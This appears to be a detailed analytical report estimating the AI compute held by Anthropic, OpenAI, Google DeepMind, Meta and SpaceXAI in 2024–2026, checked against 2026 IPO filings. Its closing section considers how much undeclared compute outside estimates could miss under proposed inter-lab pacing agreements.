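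If Anthropic used both sites fully, they gave it about 670,000 H100e and 0.9 GW. That power exceeds the 0.8 GW implied by its cloud bill, even without the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs it rented elsewhere. Project Rainier therefore supports the memo and suggests that Anthropic got more power for its money than OpenAI did. Amazon's count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is enough to cover both sites, which would have had about 1 million between them.

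The sites account for at most a little over half of the 1.19 million H100e. The rest, at least 500,000 H100e, would be in data centers that Google and Amazon share among many customers, where satellite images can't show which chips Anthropic uses. The check also isn't fully independent of the estimate, because Epoch AI used Project Rainier to set Trainium2's share. OpenAI may also have looked at the same satellite images when preparing its memo.

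Anthropic's growth rate during 2025 is less certain than its total for either year, because the two totals come from different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI had no power estimate for the end of 2024, so it divided Anthropic's cloud spending, about $3.6 billion a year, by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. It got 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The figure for the end of 2025, 1.19 million, comes from a rival's memo and implies almost sixfold growth. Using spending for both years gives growth of a little under fivefold, since the 2025 bill of $11.4 billion a year would rent about 1 million H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour.

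### Models that cloud companies host

Epoch AI's total for Anthropic's compute includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude, Anthropic's model, for their own cloud customers. Its total for OpenAI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers.

Epoch AI estimates how much of Anthropic's compute this is from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. The partners reportedly get about half the gross margin on these sales. If the margin was between 40% and 80%, their share was 20% to 40% of the revenue, and hosted sales totaled $900 million to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, over a fifth of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue that year. Because Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training, Epoch AI concludes that the hosted models accounted for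 only about 10% of the total. With hosted sales of $1.8 billion, the same reasoning would give about 18%.

For OpenAI, the figure is even less certain. In May, Epoch AI thought that adding Microsoft's chips would increase OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper limit. By September, it considered 25% a high estimate. The case for including these chips has also weakened, because OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models until April 2026, but gets none under a new agreement.

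The published estimates count the two labs differently, which makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it would under a single rule. In those estimates, Anthropic's compute is 68% of OpenAI's. Leaving out hosted models for both labs, using the 10% figure, lowers this to 61%. Including them for both, using 25% for OpenAI, lowers it to 55%. A competitor estimating how much research Anthropic could do should leave out hosted models, because a lab may not be able to move the chips that run them to other work.

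The 2025 estimate for Anthropic comes from the memo, and OpenAI might have left hosted models out of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, as it probably did for its own 1.9 GW. If so, Anthropic's total under Epoch AI's definition would be about 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI reasons that Anthropic's reported cloud bill probably includes the hosted capacity, since Anthropic pays for it, but the 2025 estimate isn't based on that bill.

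OpenAI certainly knew that the two companies treated hosting differently. Within a week of the memo, its revenue chief accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*). OpenAI calculated that its own accounting rules would remove about $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion annual revenue rate. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI thought hosted sales made up somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue by early 2026. If so, the hosted share of Anthropic's compute may also have grown since 2025.

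### DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute from the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, because DeepMind has no cloud bill to convert and Google hasn't published a power figure for it. Based on the deployment lag, Epoch estimates that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.42 million H100e to divide between DeepMind and everything else Google does.

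Google has disclosed one useful fact about this division. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. (It isn't clear whether this meant half of the power, the money or the computing capacity.) Google Cloud rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half supports Google's own products and research, of which DeepMind's work is only a part. Epoch AI therefore needs two more numbers, DeepMind's share of each half:

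0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

Applying this to 3.42 million H100e gives about 1.58 million.

Epoch AI based the 35% on a comparison with Anthropic. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first among AI companies in sales to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI accepts that order, though not the exact market shares. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its users, so Google probably used less than that to run Gemini for businesses. That would be under half of Google Cloud's compute, and Epoch AI allows for a share between 20% and 60%.

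The DeepMind estimate therefore also depends partly on OpenAI's memo. If Anthropic had more compute than the memo implies, the upper limit on the compute for Gemini's business use would be higher too. The comparison also assumes that Google needs no more compute than Anthropic per dollar of sales, which may not be true if Google charges less.

For the other half, Epoch AI looked at "Alphabet-level activities", an item in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, mostly for shared AI research and development but also for some legal, staff and charitable costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including roughly $8 billion on compute. DeepMind could probably buy more compute with the same money because it mainly uses Google's own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

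Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute cost less than $1 per H100e-hour. If Google was spending about $17.5 billion a year on AI research by late 2025 and half of that went on compute, it would have paid for about 1 million H100e at $1 an hour. The 50% share is an assumption, because nobody outside Google knows the real figure. One million H100e is close to 60% of the compute in the non-cloud half, before counting the chips that run Gemini for ordinary users. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high and doesn't use the calculation directly in its model.

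SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used 40% of Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Training isn't part of Google Cloud, so the two figures together would leave only about 10% of Google's compute for running Gemini in search and consumer apps, recommending YouTube videos, choosing advertisements, translation and self-driving cars. Google's advertising business earns about as much as Meta's, and advertising systems use a large share of Meta's chips. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the "half" that Ashkenazi described wasn't measured in compute.

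Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at 32% to 67%. Holding the number of running chips at 3.42 million H100e, that range alone gives DeepMind 1.1 million to 2.3 million, which covers most of the published interval. The next largest source of uncertainty is how many of Google's chips were running. The number Google owned adds the least uncertainty, even though estimators have put most of their effort into counting it.

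DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e if its share of Google's compute was 51% instead of 46%. No evidence available outside Google is precise enough to distinguish those shares, so the two labs are about equally likely to rank first. For 2024, Google hadn't said how much compute went to its cloud business, so Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's share was between 25% and 75%, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess". This gave an estimate of 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

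### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

Meta's compute is simpler to divide by use because the company had no cloud business in 2025, but Meta has disclosed even less about the split. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 74% of them, or 1.72 million, were running. Meta Superintelligence Labs used some of these chips to develop and run its models, and the rest mostly supported the systems that choose posts, videos and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

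Epoch AI assumes that the lab had about 52% of the running chips, or 892,000 H100e. Adding a small amount that Meta may have rented from cloud companies brings the total to about 1 million. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the assumed share, which ranges from 33% to 81%. Epoch AI calls this range rough and "vibe-sy", and the evidence for it is thin.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business rather than generative AI. The lab's share of AI spending could still be more than half, because capex also pays for things other than AI. Suppose 51% of capex went to the core business and 49% to generative AI, and AI of all kinds took 70% of capex. The core business would then have spent only 21% of capex on AI, and generative AI would have had 70% of the AI spending (49 ÷ 70). Meta's plans may also have changed, since it made this statement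 before it began hiring aggressively for the new lab.

Some analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. These figures agree, but it is unclear what either is based on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing how many people he counts as researchers.

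The evidence for 2024 is firmer. Late that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train its leading models. Epoch AI thinks Meta was unlikely to share such a cluster with its recommendation teams, so the lab's predecessor probably had at least 100,000 H100e. That would be about 18% of the 562,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta was running, and close to 15% of all it owned. Even so, the largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2024 is 248,000 H100e, with an interval of 124,000 to 480,000.

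Outsiders can be more confident that Meta's lab didn't have the most compute in 2025 than about how much it had. Meta's running chips, plus what it probably rented, came to about 1.8 million H100e. To match OpenAI, the lab would have needed more than 95% of this, leaving almost nothing for the recommendation systems that bring in most of Meta's revenue. If half the chips awaiting installation had also been running, the total would have been about 2.1 million H100e, and the lab would still have needed more than 80% of it.

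## Checking the estimates against company filings, May to November 2026

In 2026 the owners of two AI labs prepared to sell shares to the public and had to disclose their finances. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, filed its prospectus on May 20, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) followed on October 26. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and an outside auditor has to check the full-year accounts, so these figures are better evidence than a rival's memo or an executive's remark. Some are weaker than others, because accounts for part of a year are usually unaudited and auditors don't normally check figures in gigawatts.

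### Colossus and Colossus II

SpaceX runs its AI chips at two complexes near Memphis. The glossary in its *S-1/A* of June 1, an amended prospectus, defines Colossus as one data center in Memphis and Colossus II as several in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. In its next *S-1/A*, filed later that month, SpaceX reported a combined total of about 1.0 GW of "compute power", plus additional power for data center operations. The 1.0 GW seems to be IT power, since cooling would count as operations. If SpaceX meant facility power, the chips and their servers would have only about 770 MW at a PUE of 1.3.

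The prospectus summary has no chip count, so outsiders have to estimate one from the power figure. TensorFeed, a news site, reported that Colossus has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, on roughly 300 MW. Epoch AI's figure for the site is about 280,000 H100e. For both counts to be right, about 39,000 of the GPUs would have to be GB200s, and the site would need about 350 MW at the power per GPU used earlier. The reported 300 MW is therefore probably a bit low.

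That leaves about 650 MW for Colossus II, enough for 311,000 GB200s, or 790,000 H100e. The two complexes would then have had about 1.07 million H100e in mid-2026.

Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about half as much, 550,000 H100e. Both figures can be right if SpaceX added about 430 MW in the first five months of 2026, or about 206,000 GB200s. At $50,000 each, including their share of the rack and networking, the chips would cost about $10 billion. SpaceX reported $7.7 billion of capex for its AI business in the first quarter, after $12.7 billion in all of 2025. At the first-quarter pace, it would have spent almost $13 billion by the end of May, enough to cover the chips, though this doesn't show when they arrived. If some were already running in December, Epoch AI's estimate was too low.

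Press estimates of Colossus II ran much higher. In *SpaceX*, an analyst writing as robonomics put its current capacity at 550,000 GPUs. That many GB200s would need 1.15 GW of IT power, more than SpaceX reports for both complexes. The figure may be a planned total, or it may count each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Nvidia sometimes does.

The difference affects how much compute SpaceXAI has left for its own work. According to robonomics, Google rents 110,000 of the GPUs at Colossus II and Anthropic rents about 95,000, together around 40% of the site. If the site has only 311,000 GPUs, they rent about two-thirds of it. Anthropic has also taken over Colossus, so SpaceXAI would be left with about 106,000 GB200s, or 270,000 H100e. That is half of what Epoch AI estimated the lab was using at the end of 2025. Unless SpaceX has added a lot of chips since June, the compute it owns could have doubled in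 a few months while the compute its lab uses halved.

### The $1.25 billion-a-month contract

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was public earlier in May, but the price came out later, and only because SpaceX had to describe the contract to prospective shareholders in its IPO filing, as askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reported. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage on the day of the filing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

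An outsider can't work out the number of chips from the price alone. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, the rate for long contracts in August 2025, $15 billion a year would rent about 1.3 million H100e. That is more than SpaceX had at both complexes, so Anthropic must be paying far more per chip. If it gets only Colossus, it is paying about $6.10 per H100e-hour, close to CoreWeave's list price for H100s in early 2025. But SpaceX described the deal as covering both complexes. If the estimate of 95,000 GPUs at Colossus II is right, Anthropic gets about 520,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour. Google is paying about $4.50, which is between the two. Robonomics calculates that this is equivalent to $50 billion per gigawatt, over three times what a gigawatt of GB200s cost to rent in August 2025.

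Because the contract had a 90-day exit, Anthropic was also bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any one time. Many tallies of Anthropic's commitments used the contract's full value of $45 billion, which is 36 months at $1.25 billion a month.

By October, the $45 billion figure was out of date. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported from Anthropic's prospectus that the company signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2029, that is about $2.7 billion a month, more than twice the original fee. An estimate based only on SpaceX's May filing would have missed most of that total.

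*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces Anthropic's financing through other suppliers' accounts. It found that Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. If Amazon reports how much of the facility is available, outsiders will get a rough idea of whether the chips are arriving on schedule, months before any lab would disclose it.

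### Anthropic's compute spending

Anthropic's audited accounts cover 2023 to 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives compute and infrastructure expense in 2025 as 160% of revenue. Parekh, in *AI*, gives that year's revenue as $4.6 billion, so the expense was about $7.4 billion. The leaked cloud bill that Epoch AI used was $6.8 billion, about 8% lower.

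The leak may have been more accurate than that, because the two figures could cover different things. "Compute and infrastructure" may include costs that no cloud company bills for, such as work on Anthropic's own data centers. A bill can also differ from an expense if a customer pays in advance or in arrears.

The prospectus also has quarterly figures, which are more useful to an estimator than a yearly total. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of its $376 million revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier. Forlini puts the 2026 quarter at $5.6 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the half-year. An estimator can calculate the remaining periods by subtraction.

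| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| July to December 2025 | $5.0 billion | $10 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |

These figures can test how Epoch AI turned yearly bills into a spending rate for December. It assumed that Anthropic was spending $11.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. In the filed figures, spending averaged $10 billion a year in the second half of 2025 and $13 billion a year in the next quarter. A straight line between the midpoints of those periods gives about $12 billion a year at the end of December, so Epoch AI's figure was about 5% too low.

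The estimate for a year earlier is also close to the filed figure. The leaked bill for 2024 was $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that spending at the end of that year had reached a rate of $3.6 billion a year. Anthropic's filed spending in the first quarter of 2025 was equivalent to $3.8 billion a year. Spending was rising quickly, so the rate at the start of that quarter was probably somewhat below the quarter's average, and Epoch AI's estimate is either about right or a little high. This comparison checks the rate at the end of 2024, not the $2.5 billion total.

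Press reports put compute spending in the first quarter of 2026 at roughly $3 billion, about 9% below the filed $3.3 billion. Leaks about revenue were more accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 reconstruction of the company's finances, repeated a reported figure of $4.8 billion for that quarter's revenue, compared with $4.73 billion in the filing. Revenue is one well-defined number, but a company can describe its compute costs in several ways, and a journalist who sees a leaked figure may not know which one it is.

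### What the spending implies about OpenAI's 1.4 GW

The accounts are in dollars, so they provide only an indirect check on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW and was spending about $24 billion a year on compute, while Anthropic was spending about half as much. If both companies paid the same per gigawatt, Anthropic had about 0.95 GW rather than the 1.4 GW OpenAI estimated.

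The gap is still large, but smaller than before the filing. Comparing the two leaked bills for all of 2025 had given only 0.8 GW. If the memo was right, Anthropic was paying about $8.6 billion a year per gigawatt and OpenAI about $12.6 billion. Anthropic's heavy use of Trainium2 makes such a difference plausible.

The gap is narrower in H100e. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, $12 billion a year would rent about 1.05 million H100e, 11% less than the 1.19 million that Epoch AI calculated from the memo. The shortfall was about 16% with the leaked bill. Anthropic would have needed a price of about $1.15 per H100e-hour to rent 1.19 million, slightly more than the $1.10 implied by the leaked bill.

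This comparison is uneven because it uses a filed figure for Anthropic and a leaked one for OpenAI. If the leak also understated OpenAI's spending by 8%, Anthropic's share falls back to about 46%, and the implied power falls to less than 0.9 GW. Project Rainier alone would have used about that much, so Anthropic probably did pay less per gigawatt than OpenAI. The 1.4 GW figure remains plausible but unconfirmed.

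### Plans and forecasts for 2026

An estimate based on Anthropic's reported plan for the second quarter of 2026 was too high. The plan projected revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment. PitchBook, a financial data company, wrote on June 9 that compute data implied a gross margin of about 44%. Treating the other 56% of revenue as compute expense gives $6.1 billion, 9% more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic later reported. The comparison is loose because gross margin normally leaves out the cost of training new models, while Anthropic's reported expense presumably includes it.

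Revenue was $11.6 billion, 6% higher than planned. An estimator who scaled up the planned compute spending by the same proportion would have arrived at $6.5 billion, raising the error from 9% to 16%.

Over a longer period, inferring compute from revenue would have failed. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 31-fold while its compute spending grew about sixfold, so its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents. OpenAI's ratio of revenue to power was much steadier and would have been a very poor guide to Anthropic's.

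A prominent forecast for the third quarter is harder to score. On July 8, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) predicted in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Anthropic's profit for the quarter would exceed $1 billion. Anthropic added the quarter's unaudited results to its prospectus in the first amendment, filed on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was wrong for reported operating profit but may have been right for an adjusted version.

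The other cause of the loss, which matters more for estimating compute, was the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year commitments. SpaceX's contract may account for much of this spending. It would have cost $3.75 billion for the quarter at the full fee, and it could reasonably count as short-term because it has a 90-day exit.

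At $1.30 an hour, $5.0 billion a quarter would rent about 1.76 million H100e, but at the $4.50 Google is paying SpaceX, it would rent only about 510,000. An outsider who knew exactly how much Anthropic spent could therefore still be wrong by a factor of more than three about the compute bought with this part of the spending. Converting spending to compute worked fairly well for 2025 because most of the money seems to have gone through long contracts at similar prices. It will work less well for 2026 unless Anthropic says how much compute it rents on short terms, or at what price.

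### From $180 billion to $895 billion

Before the filing, outsiders could only estimate how much compute Anthropic had committed to buy by adding up announcements. inter.capital counted about $145 billion, which included more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years and the $45 billion for SpaceX. It also listed an order for 3.5 GW of TPUs but had no price for it. On September 6, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the total in Anthropic's own announcements at more than $180 billion.

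Anthropic had by then committed to far more. Global Data Center Hub reported the amounts in the company's October prospectus, and Rijo reported the last one, which is from the November amendment.

| Date | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $54.6 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | Leases signed but not yet started | $50.2 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $265.6 billion |
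| June 30, 2026 | Leases signed but not yet started | $321.4 billion |
| After June 30, 2026 | Further minimum obligations | $245 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | Estimated TPU compute, outside the commitments table | $125–150 billion |
| September 30, 2026, and after | All purchase commitments and leases signed | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice. But the total must have been at least as large as the leases alone, which came to $321.4 billion on June 30. That is nearly 1.8 times the sum of the company's announcements more than two months later. The SpaceX contract would account for only part of the difference.

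On September 29, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, estimated Anthropic's total commitments at $518 billion, based on a draft prospectus that Reuters had reported on. The public version in October left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own. Forlini added the estimate for 2028 to 2031 to $417 billion of other deals and got $542 billion to $567 billion. Parekh added up the commitments by partner and got about $800 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave roughly the same figure. A week later Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion.

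These totals differ mostly because they cover different dates and contracts. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025, but that date seems to be a mistake. Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases on that date came to at most $105 billion, even if the two don't overlap, so the deals must mostly be from 2026.

Even figures for a single supplier can vary. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, while Forlini gives $125.2 billion of five-year rent, excluding interest. They may be describing the same leases, since interest of about 9% a year would explain the difference. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the prospectus.

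The $895.4 billion is a poor measure of how much compute Anthropic has now. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, the money would last 50 years. According to Global Data Center Hub, the leases that hadn't started in June begin between 2026 and 2028, and some power and data center agreements run for 20 years. The total also includes natural gas and buildings, so dividing it by the price of a chip would overestimate the number of chips. Some agreements pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a limit, so the dollar amount could grow even if Anthropic got no more TPUs.

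Capital expenditure would understate Anthropic's compute, because the company rents nearly all of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, about 5% of its compute expense.

Anthropic's chips will also become harder to find in cloud companies' accounts. Under a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. The first opened in 2026. Chips there won't appear in Amazon's or Google's capex, although Broadcom's revenue should still include the TPUs. Anthropic commits to the buildings first and the chips later, and it now uses AMD GPUs as well as Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A building's power will therefore be a weak guide to its compute until someone learns which chips it contains.

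### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. PitchBook noted in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Parekh wrote after Anthropic's filing that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027. Until OpenAI makes the prospectus public, estimates of its 2025 spending depend on leaks, and estimates of its power depend on a statement by its finance chief.

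If the leaked figures use the same definitions, roughly $8 billion of OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill for 2025 went to research and training, and the rest went mostly to answering users. That split would be more useful to a competitor than the total, because it shows how much of the lab's compute could go toward the next model. The split also depends more on definitions than the total does, since a company has some freedom to decide whether a chip-hour counts as research.

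So far the only test of the total is an estimate Epoch AI made from OpenAI's power, which was 6% higher than its estimate from the leaked spending. If the leaked figure was 8% too low, as Anthropic's seems to have been, the spending would imply 1.77 million H100e, slightly more than the power-based estimate. But an error in one lab's leaked bill is no reason to expect the same error in another's. The two estimates also share assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting, so a mistake in those assumptions could make both wrong.

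An audited total for 2025 would establish how much OpenAI spent, but not how many chips it had, unless the prospectus also described prices, chip types or power.

### The size of the errors

The table compares estimates with figures that appeared later or came from separate evidence. It leaves out CoreWeave's revenue, because Epoch AI already knew that figure when it checked its fleet estimate, and Meta's target of 350,000 H100s, which Meta never confirmed reaching. Leaked figures for Anthropic's spending were within about 10% of the filed figures, while the two chip counts were much further off. The leaks were more accurate because someone inside or close to the company had seen the number, whereas Omdia and Epoch AI had to reconstruct the chip counts.

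| What was estimated | Estimate | Later or separate figure | Error | Status of that figure | Same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppers bought by four US cloud companies in 2024 | 975,000 (Omdia, December 2024) | 1.3 million (March 2025) | 25% low | Self-reported by Nvidia | Perhaps not; Omdia may have covered only part of the year |
| Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (Epoch AI, January 2026) | 1.4 million (February 2026) | 79% high | Self-reported by Amazon | Nearly; "landed" could mean delivered or running |
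| SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 550,000 H100e (Epoch AI, April 2026) | 1.0 GW, or about 1.07 million H100e (June 2026) | Unknown | Self-reported power; the conversion is an estimate | No; about five months apart |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion (leaked) | $7.4 billion (October 2026) | 8% low | Calculated from audited accounts | Probably; the filed figure may include more than cloud bills |
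| Anthropic's yearly spending rate at the end of 2025 | $11.4 billion (Epoch AI, September 2026) | $12 billion (October 2026) | 5% low | Another estimate, based on filed figures | Yes, apart from the same doubt about what counts |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first quarter of 2026 | $3 billion (press reports, 2026) | $3.3 billion (October 2026) | 9% low | Unaudited accounts | Probably |
| Anthropic's compute spending, second quarter of 2026 | $6.1 billion (implied by its plan, June 2026) | $5.6 billion (October 2026) | 9% high | Unaudited accounts | Roughly; the plan's figure comes from a gross margin |
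| Anthropic's power in 2025 | 1.4 GW (OpenAI, April 2026) | 0.95 GW (from spending filed in October 2026) | 47% high, if both labs paid the same per gigawatt | Another estimate | No; it is spending converted into power |
| Anthropic's commitments | $180 billion (its announcements, September 2026) | At least $321.4 billion (as of June 30, 2026) | At least 44% low | Unaudited accounts | No; many leases were never announced |
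| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e (from leaked spending, September 2026) | 1.74 million H100e (from power, September 2026) | 6% low | Another estimate, based on self-reported power | Yes |

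## How much undeclared compute the estimates would miss

By late 2026 the leading labs were publicly discussing limits on their own work. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would directly restrict how much compute companies use to make models more capable.

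Under either kind of agreement, each lab would want to know what compute the others might be using without declaring it. Outside estimates could miss this compute in three ways. Unrecorded chips are missing from every seller's records. Misattributed chips are in the records, but estimators credit them to the wrong lab or to no lab. Undisclosed use is when a lab runs undeclared work on chips that everyone knows about. Purchase data help with unrecorded and misattributed chips, but they show almost nothing about undisclosed use, because it requires no new purchase.

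### What 100,000 extra H100e could train

If Anthropic had 100,000 H100e more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025, the extra chips would be about 8% of its estimated fleet. The new total of 1.29 million H100e would be well inside the 90% interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. Anthropic is only an example here, and nothing suggests that it had these extra chips.

If the extra chips averaged 40% of their rated 8-bit speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they would perform

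100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is slightly more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known training run. Parekh repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. The extra chips would take about five months to perform that many.

The 40% is optimistic for 8-bit training. DeepSeek trained V3 at about 17% of its chips' rated 8-bit speed, and at that rate the extra chips would perform only 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

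However, a powerful model may need much less than that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 100,000 extra H100e could do 10²⁶ operations in 15 days at 40% of their rated speed, or in 34 days at 17%. Spread over 90 days, the same run would need 16,000 to 38,000 H100e, or between 1% and 3% of Anthropic's estimated fleet.

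backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those proposals assume that any cluster big enough to be dangerous is also big enough to monitor. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The figures also cover only the training of a finished model. A separate secret project would need a good deal more compute for experiments.

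Even so, Anthropic now thinks 10²⁶ is too high a threshold for regulation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵. A lab could reach that in 90 days with 1,600 to 3,800 H100e, far too few to show up in any estimate of a large lab's fleet.

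### How large a fleet would stand out

The published intervals give a rough idea of how much undeclared compute an outside estimate could catch. Suppose a lab declares a certain amount, and a verifier raises an alarm only when the outside estimate is so far above the declaration that an honest lab would set it off 5% of the time. If the estimate's errors are proportional to the size of the fleet and equally likely in either direction, the alarm goes off at

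declared compute × √(upper bound ÷ lower bound).

Anthropic's upper bound is 2.04 times its lower bound, so the alarm would go off when the estimate reached 1.43 times what Anthropic declared. If Anthropic declared 1.19 million H100e and had another 510,000 undeclared, the alarm would have an even chance of going off. With 100,000 undeclared, the chance would be about 10%, only twice that for a lab that declared everything.

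The table applies the same test to the other labs, assuming that each declares Epoch AI's central estimate.

| Lab | Undeclared H100e with a 50% chance of detection | Undeclared H100e with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 560,000 | 1.3 million |
| Anthropic | 510,000 | 1.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 930,000 | 2.4 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 640,000 | 1.7 million |

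For DeepMind and Meta's lab, the amounts in the last column are impossible. Adding 2.4 million H100e to DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million gives more than the 3.42 million that all of Google was running. Even if DeepMind had been using every AI chip Google had, this test would have had less than a 95% chance of detecting the undeclared compute.

Even these results make the estimates look better than they are, because hidden chips raise an estimate only if they affect the evidence behind it. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI starts from the power capacity OpenAI itself published. If OpenAI had left out a site, the estimate would have missed it too. The figure for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's memo, and nobody has explained publicly how OpenAI would have learned about a site that Anthropic kept secret.

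Epoch AI has much better evidence for SpaceXAI, including chip counts from company statements and satellite images of the sites. It estimates that the lab was using 635,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Adding 100,000 H100e to the central estimate would still leave it inside that interval. Most of the uncertainty is about timing, because SpaceX has not published its capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster, which totals 278,000 H100e, was running by then.

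### The size of each gap

Few of Nvidia's chips are likely to be missing from its accounts, because auditors check its revenue. But outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from that revenue, and their estimates can be too low. Epoch AI's count of Blackwells, for example, was almost 1.2 million H100e below Nvidia's. Nvidia's revenue included those chips, but a verifier relying on the estimate would not have known they existed.

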